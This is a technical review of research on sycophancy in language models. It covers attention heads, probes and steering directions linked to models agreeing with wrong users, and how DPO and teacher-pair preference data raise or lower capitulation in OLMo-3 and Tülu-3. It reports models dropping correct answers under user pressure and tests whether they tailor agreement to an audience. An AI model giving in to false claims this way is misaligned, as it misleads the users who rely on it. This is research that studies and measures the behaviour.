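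In the largest models, the shared heads were not necessary. When Pandey replaced their outputs with averages, agreement rose by 3.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B (confidence interval −10 to +17) and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. On a separate measure of necessity, the heads scored +12.9% in Mistral-7B but −5.2% and −20.1% in the two Llama models.

Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy, since the shared heads make up only about 1% of all heads at this size and others could take over their role. Redundancy would explain the ablation's small effect, but it doesn't predict negative scores. Patching the shared heads changed the replies of both Llama models much more than patching random heads did. The shared heads can therefore influence the reply at this size, though the model doesn't seem to depend on them.

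### Whether the signal is present when the model gives in

Showing that a model registers an error and agrees anyway requires finding the error signal in cases where it agreed. Pandey also computed a direction for the first task by subtracting the average activation for true claims from the average for false ones. The average for false claims includes all of them, whatever the model replied. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of the false claims in the ablation test, so an average over such prompts mostly reflects cases where the model registered the error and rejected the claim.

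The direction may also partly represent the reply itself. Pandey measured it just before the model answered "Am I correct?", when the model was often about to reject the false claims and accept the true ones. In Gemma, the output matrix linked one end of the direction to words such as "neither" and "none", and the other to "yes", "yep" and "agreed". Removing the direction from Gemma-2-27B raised agreement with false claims from 10.5% to 100%. Removing either an error signal or a direction for saying no could have this effect.

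One of Pandey's tests does separate the cases where the model resisted the user from those where it gave in. It uses the logit lens to compare how strongly the model favoured the right reply in each group. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the groups peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the last layer. In Mistral's chat model, it also peaked before the last layer. Pandey takes this as a sign that the model first reaches the right answer and late layers then override it.

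However, an override should produce nearly the reverse pattern. If the model had first reached the right reply in both groups, the groups should have looked alike in the middle layers and separated near the end. The large difference at layer 19 suggests that the model already favoured the right reply much less in the cases where it would give in. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the final layer, which Pandey interprets as showing no distinct override.

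Ying and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had switched to the user's wrong answer. In those cases, their probes for falsehood worked poorly in chat models. Pandey's probes, which were trained to tell wrong users from right ones, did better. They separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Pandey attributes the discrepancy to the type of probe, arguing that probes fitted in the usual way pick up features peculiar to one task, while a difference of averages keeps the features that tasks share. But the paper's appendix describes the successful probes as ordinary logistic regressions on the residual stream. The choice of cases is a simpler explanation. An error signal may be easy to detect across all the prompts in which a user is wrong, but weak in those where the model goes along with the error.

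Some behaviour also looks more like blind agreement. Gupta and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b a hint from a user who began, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong". The model chose the option the user named on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the hint.

In another of their tests, Tülu-3-8B gave in on 84% of arithmetic problems when it answered at once, but on only 10% when it reasoned first. A model that had already registered the error would have gained less from working out the sum, so Tülu probably gave in on many of the arithmetic problems because it hadn't checked the answer. On knowledge questions, where it can't recompute the answer, reasoning reduced the rate only from 92% to 64%.

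The same researchers tested whether models give in because they are unsure. A model's confidence without the hint partly predicted which answers would change (AUROC 0.69). But steering models towards greater confidence, in 13 settings across four model families, had no consistent effect on how often they gave in.

Both accounts may be right for different prompts. When a user asks "Am I correct?", the model has to assess the claim. If the user instead attaches an opinion to a multiple-choice question, the model only has to choose an answer, and the opinion can influence that choice without the model ever assessing it. Chen and colleagues' results fit the second case, because information about the opinion had already reached the final position before the model began to retrieve an answer.

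### What stays the same when training changes the behaviour

Pandey compared checkpoints whose behaviour differed and looked for quantities that stayed the same.

| Comparison | Training that differs | Agreement with false claims | What stayed similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B | All of post-training | 39%, then 3.5% | Top heads shared by the two tasks: 57 of 72, then 51 of 72 |
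| Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B | DPO, perhaps also SFT | 3.6 times as high in Zephyr | Correlation between the tasks' head scores: 0.846, then 0.848 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after anti-sycophancy DPO | DPO only | 28%, then 2% | Probe AUROC: 0.844, then 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT before and after anti-sycophancy DPO | DPO only | 52%, then 28% | Probe AUROC: 0.674, then 0.648 |

The two Llama models share a base model but differ in their post-training as a whole. Pandey calls the change an "RLHF refresh", but the comparison can't separate the effects of preference optimisation from those of SFT. The head counts also compare two tasks within each model, so they don't show that the 51 shared heads in the newer model were among the 57 in the older one.

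Removing the direction for false claims raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey concludes that the new training masked the circuit without removing it. The newer model does seem to rely more on this direction when it resists users. But if that were the whole change, removing the direction should have made the two models about equal. The published figures imply that, without it, the older model agrees with about 49.5% of false claims and the newer one with about 30.5%, so some of the improvement must come from something else.

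Zephyr is the only case in the table where training made the model agree more. Pandey describes the comparison as one of DPO alone but doesn't specify the starting Mistral checkpoint. Zephyr's developers applied SFT to Mistral's base model before DPO, so SFT may have contributed to the increase. In either case, the relation between the two tasks' head scores hardly changed while agreement more than tripled, so a change in that relation can't explain the increase.

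Pandey identifies only one checkpoint as an untuned base model, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its top 15 heads for each of the two tasks had 7 in common, 10.5 times the number expected by chance. Pandey concludes that alignment strengthened a structure that was already there. But the Qwen2.5-1.5B model in the main comparison, apparently the chat version, had 11 of its top 19 in common, 10.2 times the number expected by chance, so the overlap relative to chance did not increase.

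The base model's result fits the finding by Du and colleagues that chat models inherit their direction for truth from pretraining. Chat models plausibly inherit an error signal too, but that wouldn't show that the base model also contained the mechanism that makes a chat model give in. Similarly, toxic vectors remained in GPT-2 after DPO but did not account for most of DPO's effect.

### Training two models to disagree with wrong users

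The anti-sycophancy experiment isolates preference optimisation better than the other comparisons. Pandey built 1,000 preference pairs from trivia questions. When the user was wrong, the preferred reply corrected the mistake and the rejected one agreed. The set also included pairs in which the user was right and the preferred reply agreed, which kept the model from learning to disagree with everyone. The training adjusted small matrices added to the attention layers and left the original weights frozen.

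As a control, Pandey trained each model on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected replies assigned at random. This sham training used the same number of updates but gave the model no consistent preference to learn. Any effect of training in general should therefore appear in both the sham-trained models and those trained on the real preferences.

Agreement with false claims fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma. The published rates are consistent with a test of 50 false claims per model, which would mean Mistral went from 14 agreements to 1 and Gemma from 26 to 14. Gemma's starting rate is higher here than in the ablation test, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

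Before the experiment, Pandey decided that a change of less than 0.05 in the probe's AUROC would not count as meaningful. AUROC fell by 0.008 in Mistral and 0.026 in Gemma, while sham training changed it by at most 0.002. The evidence that there was no meaningful change is fairly strong in Mistral. It is weaker in Gemma, where the probe started only 0.174 above chance, so the permitted change of 0.05 was more than a quarter of the signal.

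We would expect the error signal to persist like this if the training worked by using it. The preference pairs rewarded the model for rejecting false claims and accepting true ones, which it couldn't have learned to do if it had stopped distinguishing between them. DPO may have increased the signal's effect on the reply, or it may have reduced the effect of the user's opinion. The probe measures neither effect, so it can't show whether the mechanism for giving in survived. Patching the opinion heads before and after the same DPO run would test this more directly.

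Both models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment shows the effect of another round of DPO on a finished chat model, not how the original rounds made it agreeable. A small, unreviewed series on a personal website, beginning with *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, used SFT to make Qwen3-8B more sycophantic, then largely reversed the change with DPO. The model relearned the sycophancy in 5 training steps, while the original model took more than 50 to reach the same level.

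### What may be lost or left behind

Training on factual errors might not affect agreement on matters of opinion. Pandey found that agreeing with contested claims involved many of the same heads as the factual tasks, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Silencing the shared heads changed such agreement only slightly, raising it in one of the two models, Gemma and Llama, and lowering it in the other.

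In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) suggest that this separation depends on the model. They studied conversations in which the user pushed back against either a factual correction or a neutral stance. Unlike Pandey, they compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each vector worked well on the other kind of conversation.

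In Llama-3.1-8B the cosine was −0.11. Steering with the opinion vector changed how often the model gave in on opinions by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. The researchers took the activations from the end of the model's second reply, so the vectors may partly represent what the model had just written rather than what led it to give in. Even so, a treatment designed for factual errors seems less likely to carry over to opinions in Llama than in Gemma.

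Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer a third account of giving in. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. This account doesn't require the model to hide what it has registered. They told four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A false claim from the user changed the models' answers about equally in both cases.

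If the models represented the right answer internally and agreed only to please the user, they should have given in less when the user couldn't see the reply. The result counts against the idea that models tailor their agreement to their audience. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that models register an error but override it, because a model could have learned in training to agree regardless of the audience.

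If the third account is right, reducing sycophancy may also make a model less willing to accept good corrections. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the credible source's suggestions would have corrected a wrong answer. Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt either kind of suggestion, as did steering in the open models.

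The researchers also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This left most of the models' other abilities intact but made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Gupta and colleagues found a similar drawback when they cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its original level. This removed 75% of the extra giving in when the suggestion was wrong, but also 76% of the accuracy gain when it was right.

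## How preference optimisation makes giving in more likely

Pandey used DPO to make models agree less often with users who are wrong. Ordinary preference training can make them agree more often, partly because of the training objective.

### What the objective does to the odds of a reply

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective introduced earlier asks for the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise

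$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Because $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator isn't yet a probability distribution, because over all replies it adds up to some number $Z(x)$ rather than to 1. Dividing it by that number gives

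$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

In this solution, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model already gave the reply. The exponential raises or lowers it according to the reward. A small $\beta$ makes differences in reward count for more, while a large one keeps the model close to where it started. $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and it cancels when we compare two replies:

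$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds that the reference model started with. Suppose the reference model has answered "helium" and, when the user objects, gives in with a probability of 10%. For simplicity, assume it has only one way to give in and one way to hold firm. If the reply that gives in scores 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of giving in by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1/9 to about 0.82, which is a probability of about 45%.

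If the reference model had given in only once in a million times, the same reward lead of 0.2 would raise this to about seven in a million, and a lead of about 1.4 would raise it to about half the time. The formula can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but language models give every possible reply some probability, however small, so the formula doesn't limit training to behaviour that anyone had seen before.

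DPO has the same ideal solution, with a reward implied by the preference pairs.

### Many networks can produce the same odds

The formula describes the probabilities of replies, and very different networks can produce the same probabilities. A developer could sample from $\pi^*$ without any training by drawing many replies from the reference model and choosing one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which would leave the network unchanged. The developer could also train a new network from scratch to imitate $\pi^*$, and it might share no heads or directions with the reference model.

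Fine-tuning falls somewhere between these extremes. In the earlier toy example, a stronger response to the user's opinion and a new mismatch detector moved the answer by the same amount, so both could satisfy the formula equally well. The new odds can therefore be a multiple of the old ones even if the new mechanism isn't a stronger version of the old one.

The formula also treats each prompt separately. In the ideal solution, rewarding replies about cooking has no effect on how the model responds when someone disputes its answer about helium. In a real network, the same weights process both prompts, so training on one can change the reply to the other. How far these changes spread depends on the network's existing structure, which the formula leaves out.

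### When a learned reward favours agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the formula to work out when optimisation makes a model agree with false beliefs. (Its authors are a different team from the one that studied in-context updating.) Shapira and colleagues divide the possible replies to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies that this model would write, and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. After optimisation,

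$$\text{odds of agreeing} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The increase in percentage points also depends on how undecided the model was. If $m_1$ is three times $m_0$, a model that agreed half the time will agree 75% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only about 3% of the time. So a model that is sure of its answer regardless of what the user believes will change little.

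When optimisation is weak, the condition depends only on whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. When it is strong, a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5, so corrections average 0.5. With $\beta = 10$, the odds of agreeing rise by about 4%, but with $\beta = 1$ they fall by more than four-fifths, because the few high-scoring corrections make up most of $m_0$. More optimisation therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, even if agreeing replies have a higher reward on average.

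Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the people who rate replies. If the usual logistic model of preferences fits the raters exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing replies and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. If nine in ten of them beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreeing replies win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward is higher on average for corrections. If the logistic model fits the raters imperfectly, their bias towards agreement has to exceed an allowance for the error to guarantee that agreeing replies get the higher average reward.

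Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

The proofs assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches $\pi^*$. No real system meets these assumptions. The theory also gives a condition under which sycophancy grows, so whether it grows in practice depends on which responses real reward models score higher.

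### What public reward models prefer

The researchers took prompts from the question-answering tests that Sharma and colleagues built. In some prompts the user states an opinion, and in the others the user objects to an answer without giving a reason. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

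The correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%, which met the condition for weak optimisation to amplify agreement. That share was slightly higher for bare pushback and similar for all three reward models.

These figures may overstate the preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions could also produce different styles, and a reward model might score an encouraging tone higher. Their list of prompt templates also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. If the figures include those prompts, part of the measured preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers.

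They next tested whether the preferences predict behaviour, using best-of-$N$ selection, in which an SFT model writes $N$ replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If the model gives in 10% of the time and such replies always score highest, choosing from eight replies raises the rate to $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. As $N$ grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

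This result shows that the preferences measured on instructed replies carry over to replies a model writes on its own. It is also a practical example of output becoming more sycophantic without any internal change, because best-of-$N$ does not change the model's weights.

A public model trained by reinforcement learning from the same SFT checkpoint was also more sycophantic than that checkpoint. This comparison isolates the preference stage, unlike most comparisons between base and chat models. But the researchers didn't run the training, so they can't show that the preferences they measured in their reward models caused the increase in sycophancy.

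Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the helium example, this comes to $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, exactly the amount by which the reward favoured giving in. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to keep agreement from rising above the reference model's level, this penalty changes the outcome of training least. They don't train a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. The penalty only prevents an increase, so any sycophancy already present after SFT would remain. It also requires a reliable way to detect both the user's false belief and the model's agreement.

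### Capitulation in OLMo-3 and Tülu-3

The rise from 12% to 32% that Blank and colleagues measured during OLMo-3-7B's DPO stage is an average over the 11 challenges that name no alternative. Capitulation then stayed about level during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. During DPO, the odds rose by a factor of

$$\frac{0.32/0.68}{0.12/0.88} \approx 3.45,$$

or 1.24 in log-odds. With the unrounded rates of 12.5% and 31.6%, the factor is about 3.2.

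The 1.24 figure can't be read as the reward difference divided by $\beta$, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time and the figure reflects an average over very different changes. For one challenge, the rate rose from 16.0% to 22.1%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. For another, it rose from 1.6% to 19.0%, which multiplies them by 14. A third challenge changed no answers at either stage. The models also always gave their most probable answer, so the rates count the questions on which a different letter became the most probable. A small shift in probabilities could change many answers if the top letters were nearly tied, or none if they weren't.

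The absolute rates depend on the questions too. All 49 checkpoints in the study, including some weak ones, gave a correct first answer to only 1,032 of the 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from these, and they lean towards simple facts from subjects such as marketing and high-school psychology. On 500 other questions that the OLMo-3 SFT model had answered correctly, it gave in 22.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as on the 1,000.

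The researchers also tried six challenges that name a wrong option, such as "No, the answer is B. Correct yourself immediately". DPO's effect looks very different with these challenges.

| Checkpoint | No alternative named | Wrong alternative named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu-3-8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
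| Tülu-3-8B after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu-3-8B, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

Before DPO, OLMo-3 already gave in almost every time the user named an alternative answer. DPO had little room to increase this kind of capitulation, so its effect appears only when the model must find a replacement answer itself. In the official Tülu-3 model, DPO slightly reduced both kinds of capitulation. Yao and colleagues also found a decrease for Tülu-3 under bare pushback, but they found an increase for OLMo-2.

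A different set of preference pairs reversed the result in Tülu-3. The official pairs used replies from a varied pool of models, with GPT-4-style judging. Blank and colleagues kept the same SFT checkpoint and prompts but used Qwen3-32B to write every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write every rejected one. The trained model gave in to 27.0% of the challenges that named no alternative, more than twice the SFT rate, but its rate for challenges that named one fell from 71.4% to 59.7%.

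The same training run therefore made one kind of capitulation more common and the other less common. A general increase in willingness to please would have raised both. The result is easier to explain if DPO changed how the model responds when a user rejects its answer, separately from how it adopts an answer the user suggests. This is consistent with the finding that the two responses rely on largely different early attention heads in Llama, though nobody has traced the heads in this retrained model.

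### Learning from the difference between two teachers

OLMo-3's own recipe pairs a large Qwen model with a small one to make about 125,000 of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs, on the principle that a student can learn from the difference between a stronger and a weaker teacher. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse replies from a pool of 23 models. The large-and-small pairs alone raised capitulation to 38.1%, while the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised it to 21.1%.

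If model $C$ writes every preferred reply and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. A reply earns more the more typical it is of $C$ rather than $R$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the student's tendency to give in by the ratio between the two teachers' tendencies, so the student can become more sycophantic than either teacher. Qwen3-32B gave in on 13.6% of the questions and Qwen3-0.6B on 0.6%, while the student trained on their replies gave in on 38.1%.

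To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students from the OLMo-3 SFT checkpoint with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The log ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. The table shows seven of the pairs.

| Preferred replies from | Rejected replies from | Log-ratio of teachers' rates | Student's capitulation |
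|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | +0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | −0.5 | 11.9% |

The ratio can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, but training a student to prefer the 14B model's replies doubled how often it gave in, while training it to prefer the 4B model's replies roughly halved that rate. In the Qwen and Llama pairs, students gave in more when the preferred replies came from the larger teacher, even when both teachers gave in at about the same rate. The students may be learning some other trait of larger models, such as a readiness to reconsider an answer when asked. The two OLMo-2 pairs count against this, because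 the smaller model is the more sycophantic one there and the student gave in more when its replies were preferred.

Reversing the original labels cut capitulation to 0.6%, but the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it had become so wordy that about a fifth of its answers reached the length limit before giving a letter. The model also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option.

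The contrast between preferred and rejected replies seems to matter more than the particular formula. Six other objectives (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) also use contrasting signals, and with OLMo-3's preference data they all produced rates between 32% and 45%. The figures for IPO and one version of APO are unreliable, because the second answer contained no readable letter 27% and 49% of the time, respectively. ORPO and SimPO had the same effect even though they don't use a reference model, so the KL formula doesn't directly describe them.

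SFT on the preferred replies alone, which only trains the student to imitate them, reached just 21.3%. More than half of the increase under DPO therefore came from also training the student away from the rejected replies.

### Preference data with almost no examples of giving in

The OLMo-3 preference data contain almost no examples of models being rewarded for dropping correct answers, though one would expect a model that learns to do this to have seen such examples. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. Blank and colleagues searched these for phrases such as "no, that's wrong", had a model check the matches, and found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In all 11, both replies did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

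The model could instead have learned a general rule that agreement is good, as Shapira's theory allows. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 score how far each final reply in a pair endorsed the user's position, without telling it which one was preferred. When exactly one reply endorsed the user's belief, it was the preferred reply 10.6% of the time if the belief was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

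These labels reward a model for telling true claims from false ones, so on this evidence a bias towards agreement can't explain why capitulation rose in OLMo-3. The test covers only agreement with a position in the user's last message, so it wouldn't detect differences in how firmly replies state their conclusions or how readily they follow instructions. Either could affect how a student model responds when someone disputes its answer.

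The researchers tried to reduce capitulation by removing the preference pairs they suspected of causing it. They computed how the model's activations on the challenge questions had changed between SFT and DPO, then scored each pair by how closely the difference between its two replies matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs left capitulation about as high as before. In the study that introduced the method, removing 30,000 examples had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

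A second method searched for the pairs most likely to make the model give in. Training on the top 25,000 raised capitulation by less than 3 points more than training on a random 25,000. The method can work, though, since it found examples that increased sycophancy in a different preference dataset.

Training on random subsets of the large-and-small pairs produced capitulation rates of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, the last of which is about the level of the official DPO model. Particular examples therefore matter little, and any filter that leaves a few tens of thousands of typical pairs will also leave most of the effect.

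### Smaller changes on other tests

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training plays only a secondary role. They ran three tests on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 (an open model with 3 billion parameters) at each stage of training. The first, SycEval, measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The second, based on the questions of Perez and colleagues, measures agreement with a user's opinions. The third, ELEPHANT, covers social sycophancy, such as comforting users or accepting their view of a dispute when they ask for advice.

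| Test | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | 53.4%, then 48.0% | 60.5%, then 63.8% | 50.9%, then 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8%, then 91.8% | 79.6%, then 81.8% | 84.8%, then 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6%, then 74.2% | 83.9%, then 87.9% | 74.5%, then 73.7% |

The first figure in each cell is for the SFT model and the second for the model after preference training. Scores rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were in OLMo 3.

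The 3.3-point rise in OLMo 3's dropped answers seems inconsistent with the 19 points that Blank and colleagues found at the same stage. Much of the difference probably comes from how the model was challenged. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write rebuttals of increasing force, which could include "I think it's…" and go on to justifications and citations. These resemble the challenges that name an alternative, and OLMo 3 already gave in to those almost every time after SFT. Preference training can therefore have a large effect on how often the same model gives in when the user only objects, but a small effect when the user argues for another answer.

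The paper also summarises its results by dividing each SFT score by the later score, which makes the preference stage look less important than it may be. Tülu 3's SFT model has 92% of the DPO model's score for agreeing with opinions, but a model that ignored the user would score 50% on this test. If both scores are measured from that 50% baseline, the SFT model has 83% of the DPO model's score. In terms of the formula, DPO doubled the odds of agreement.

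Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each finished model that separates choosing the user's opinion from choosing the opposite one, and measured how far the training texts lie along it. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples in SmolLM3, higher in Tülu 3 and lower in OLMo 3. Since the models see 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training, the researchers conclude that the models encounter sycophancy mostly during SFT.

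That comparison suits SFT better than DPO, which trains on the difference between two replies rather than their average level. Preferred replies lay further along the direction than rejected ones in all three models. But capitulation on SycEval rose after preference training only in OLMo 3, so this difference doesn't predict whether capitulation will rise. The highest-scoring texts often contained words such as "glad" and "fun" and described named people, which suggests that the direction partly measures a cheerful tone.

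### An existing disposition or a new one

If the preference data contain little about giving in, the behaviour must come from how the network generalises. One explanation is that the SFT model already tended to change its answer under pressure, and the difference between the two teachers happened to strengthen that tendency. The effect grows smoothly with the amount of data, doesn't depend on special examples and reverses when the labels are swapped, as one would expect if training were strengthening or weakening an existing tendency.

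An experiment that Blank and colleagues ran for another purpose gives this explanation some direct support. In its instructions, they told the OLMo-3 SFT model that it yields to social pressure and adopts the other person's suggestion after a challenge. On the 500 other questions, capitulation rose from 22.6% to 38.6%, while accuracy on first answers stayed about the same. No weights had changed, so the SFT model was already capable of dropping correct answers more often when challenged. The researchers had picked this wording as the most effective of 12. Telling the model that it was "extremely sycophantic" had almost no effect.

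However, a model that can yield when instructed may not use the same components when DPO makes it yield without being told to. Smooth growth in capitulation is also weak evidence of reuse, because gradient descent can build a new computation gradually from a signal spread over thousands of ordinary examples. Training on reversed labels shows that the SFT model's 12% capitulation rate could be reduced, but not that the additional capitulation under the original labels came from the same source.

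The paper's only analysis of activations, which it uses for filtering, subtracts the SFT model's average activations from the DPO model's and finds that the difference has its largest causal role at layer 20. Each model reads its own replies, and the DPO model's more often contain a changed answer, so part of the difference reflects the words in the replies rather than a change in the network. Running both models on identical conversations, stopped just before the second answer, would remove this problem. If adding the resulting vector to the SFT model made it give in as often as the DPO model, the later-layer processing needed for giving in must already have existed before preference training.
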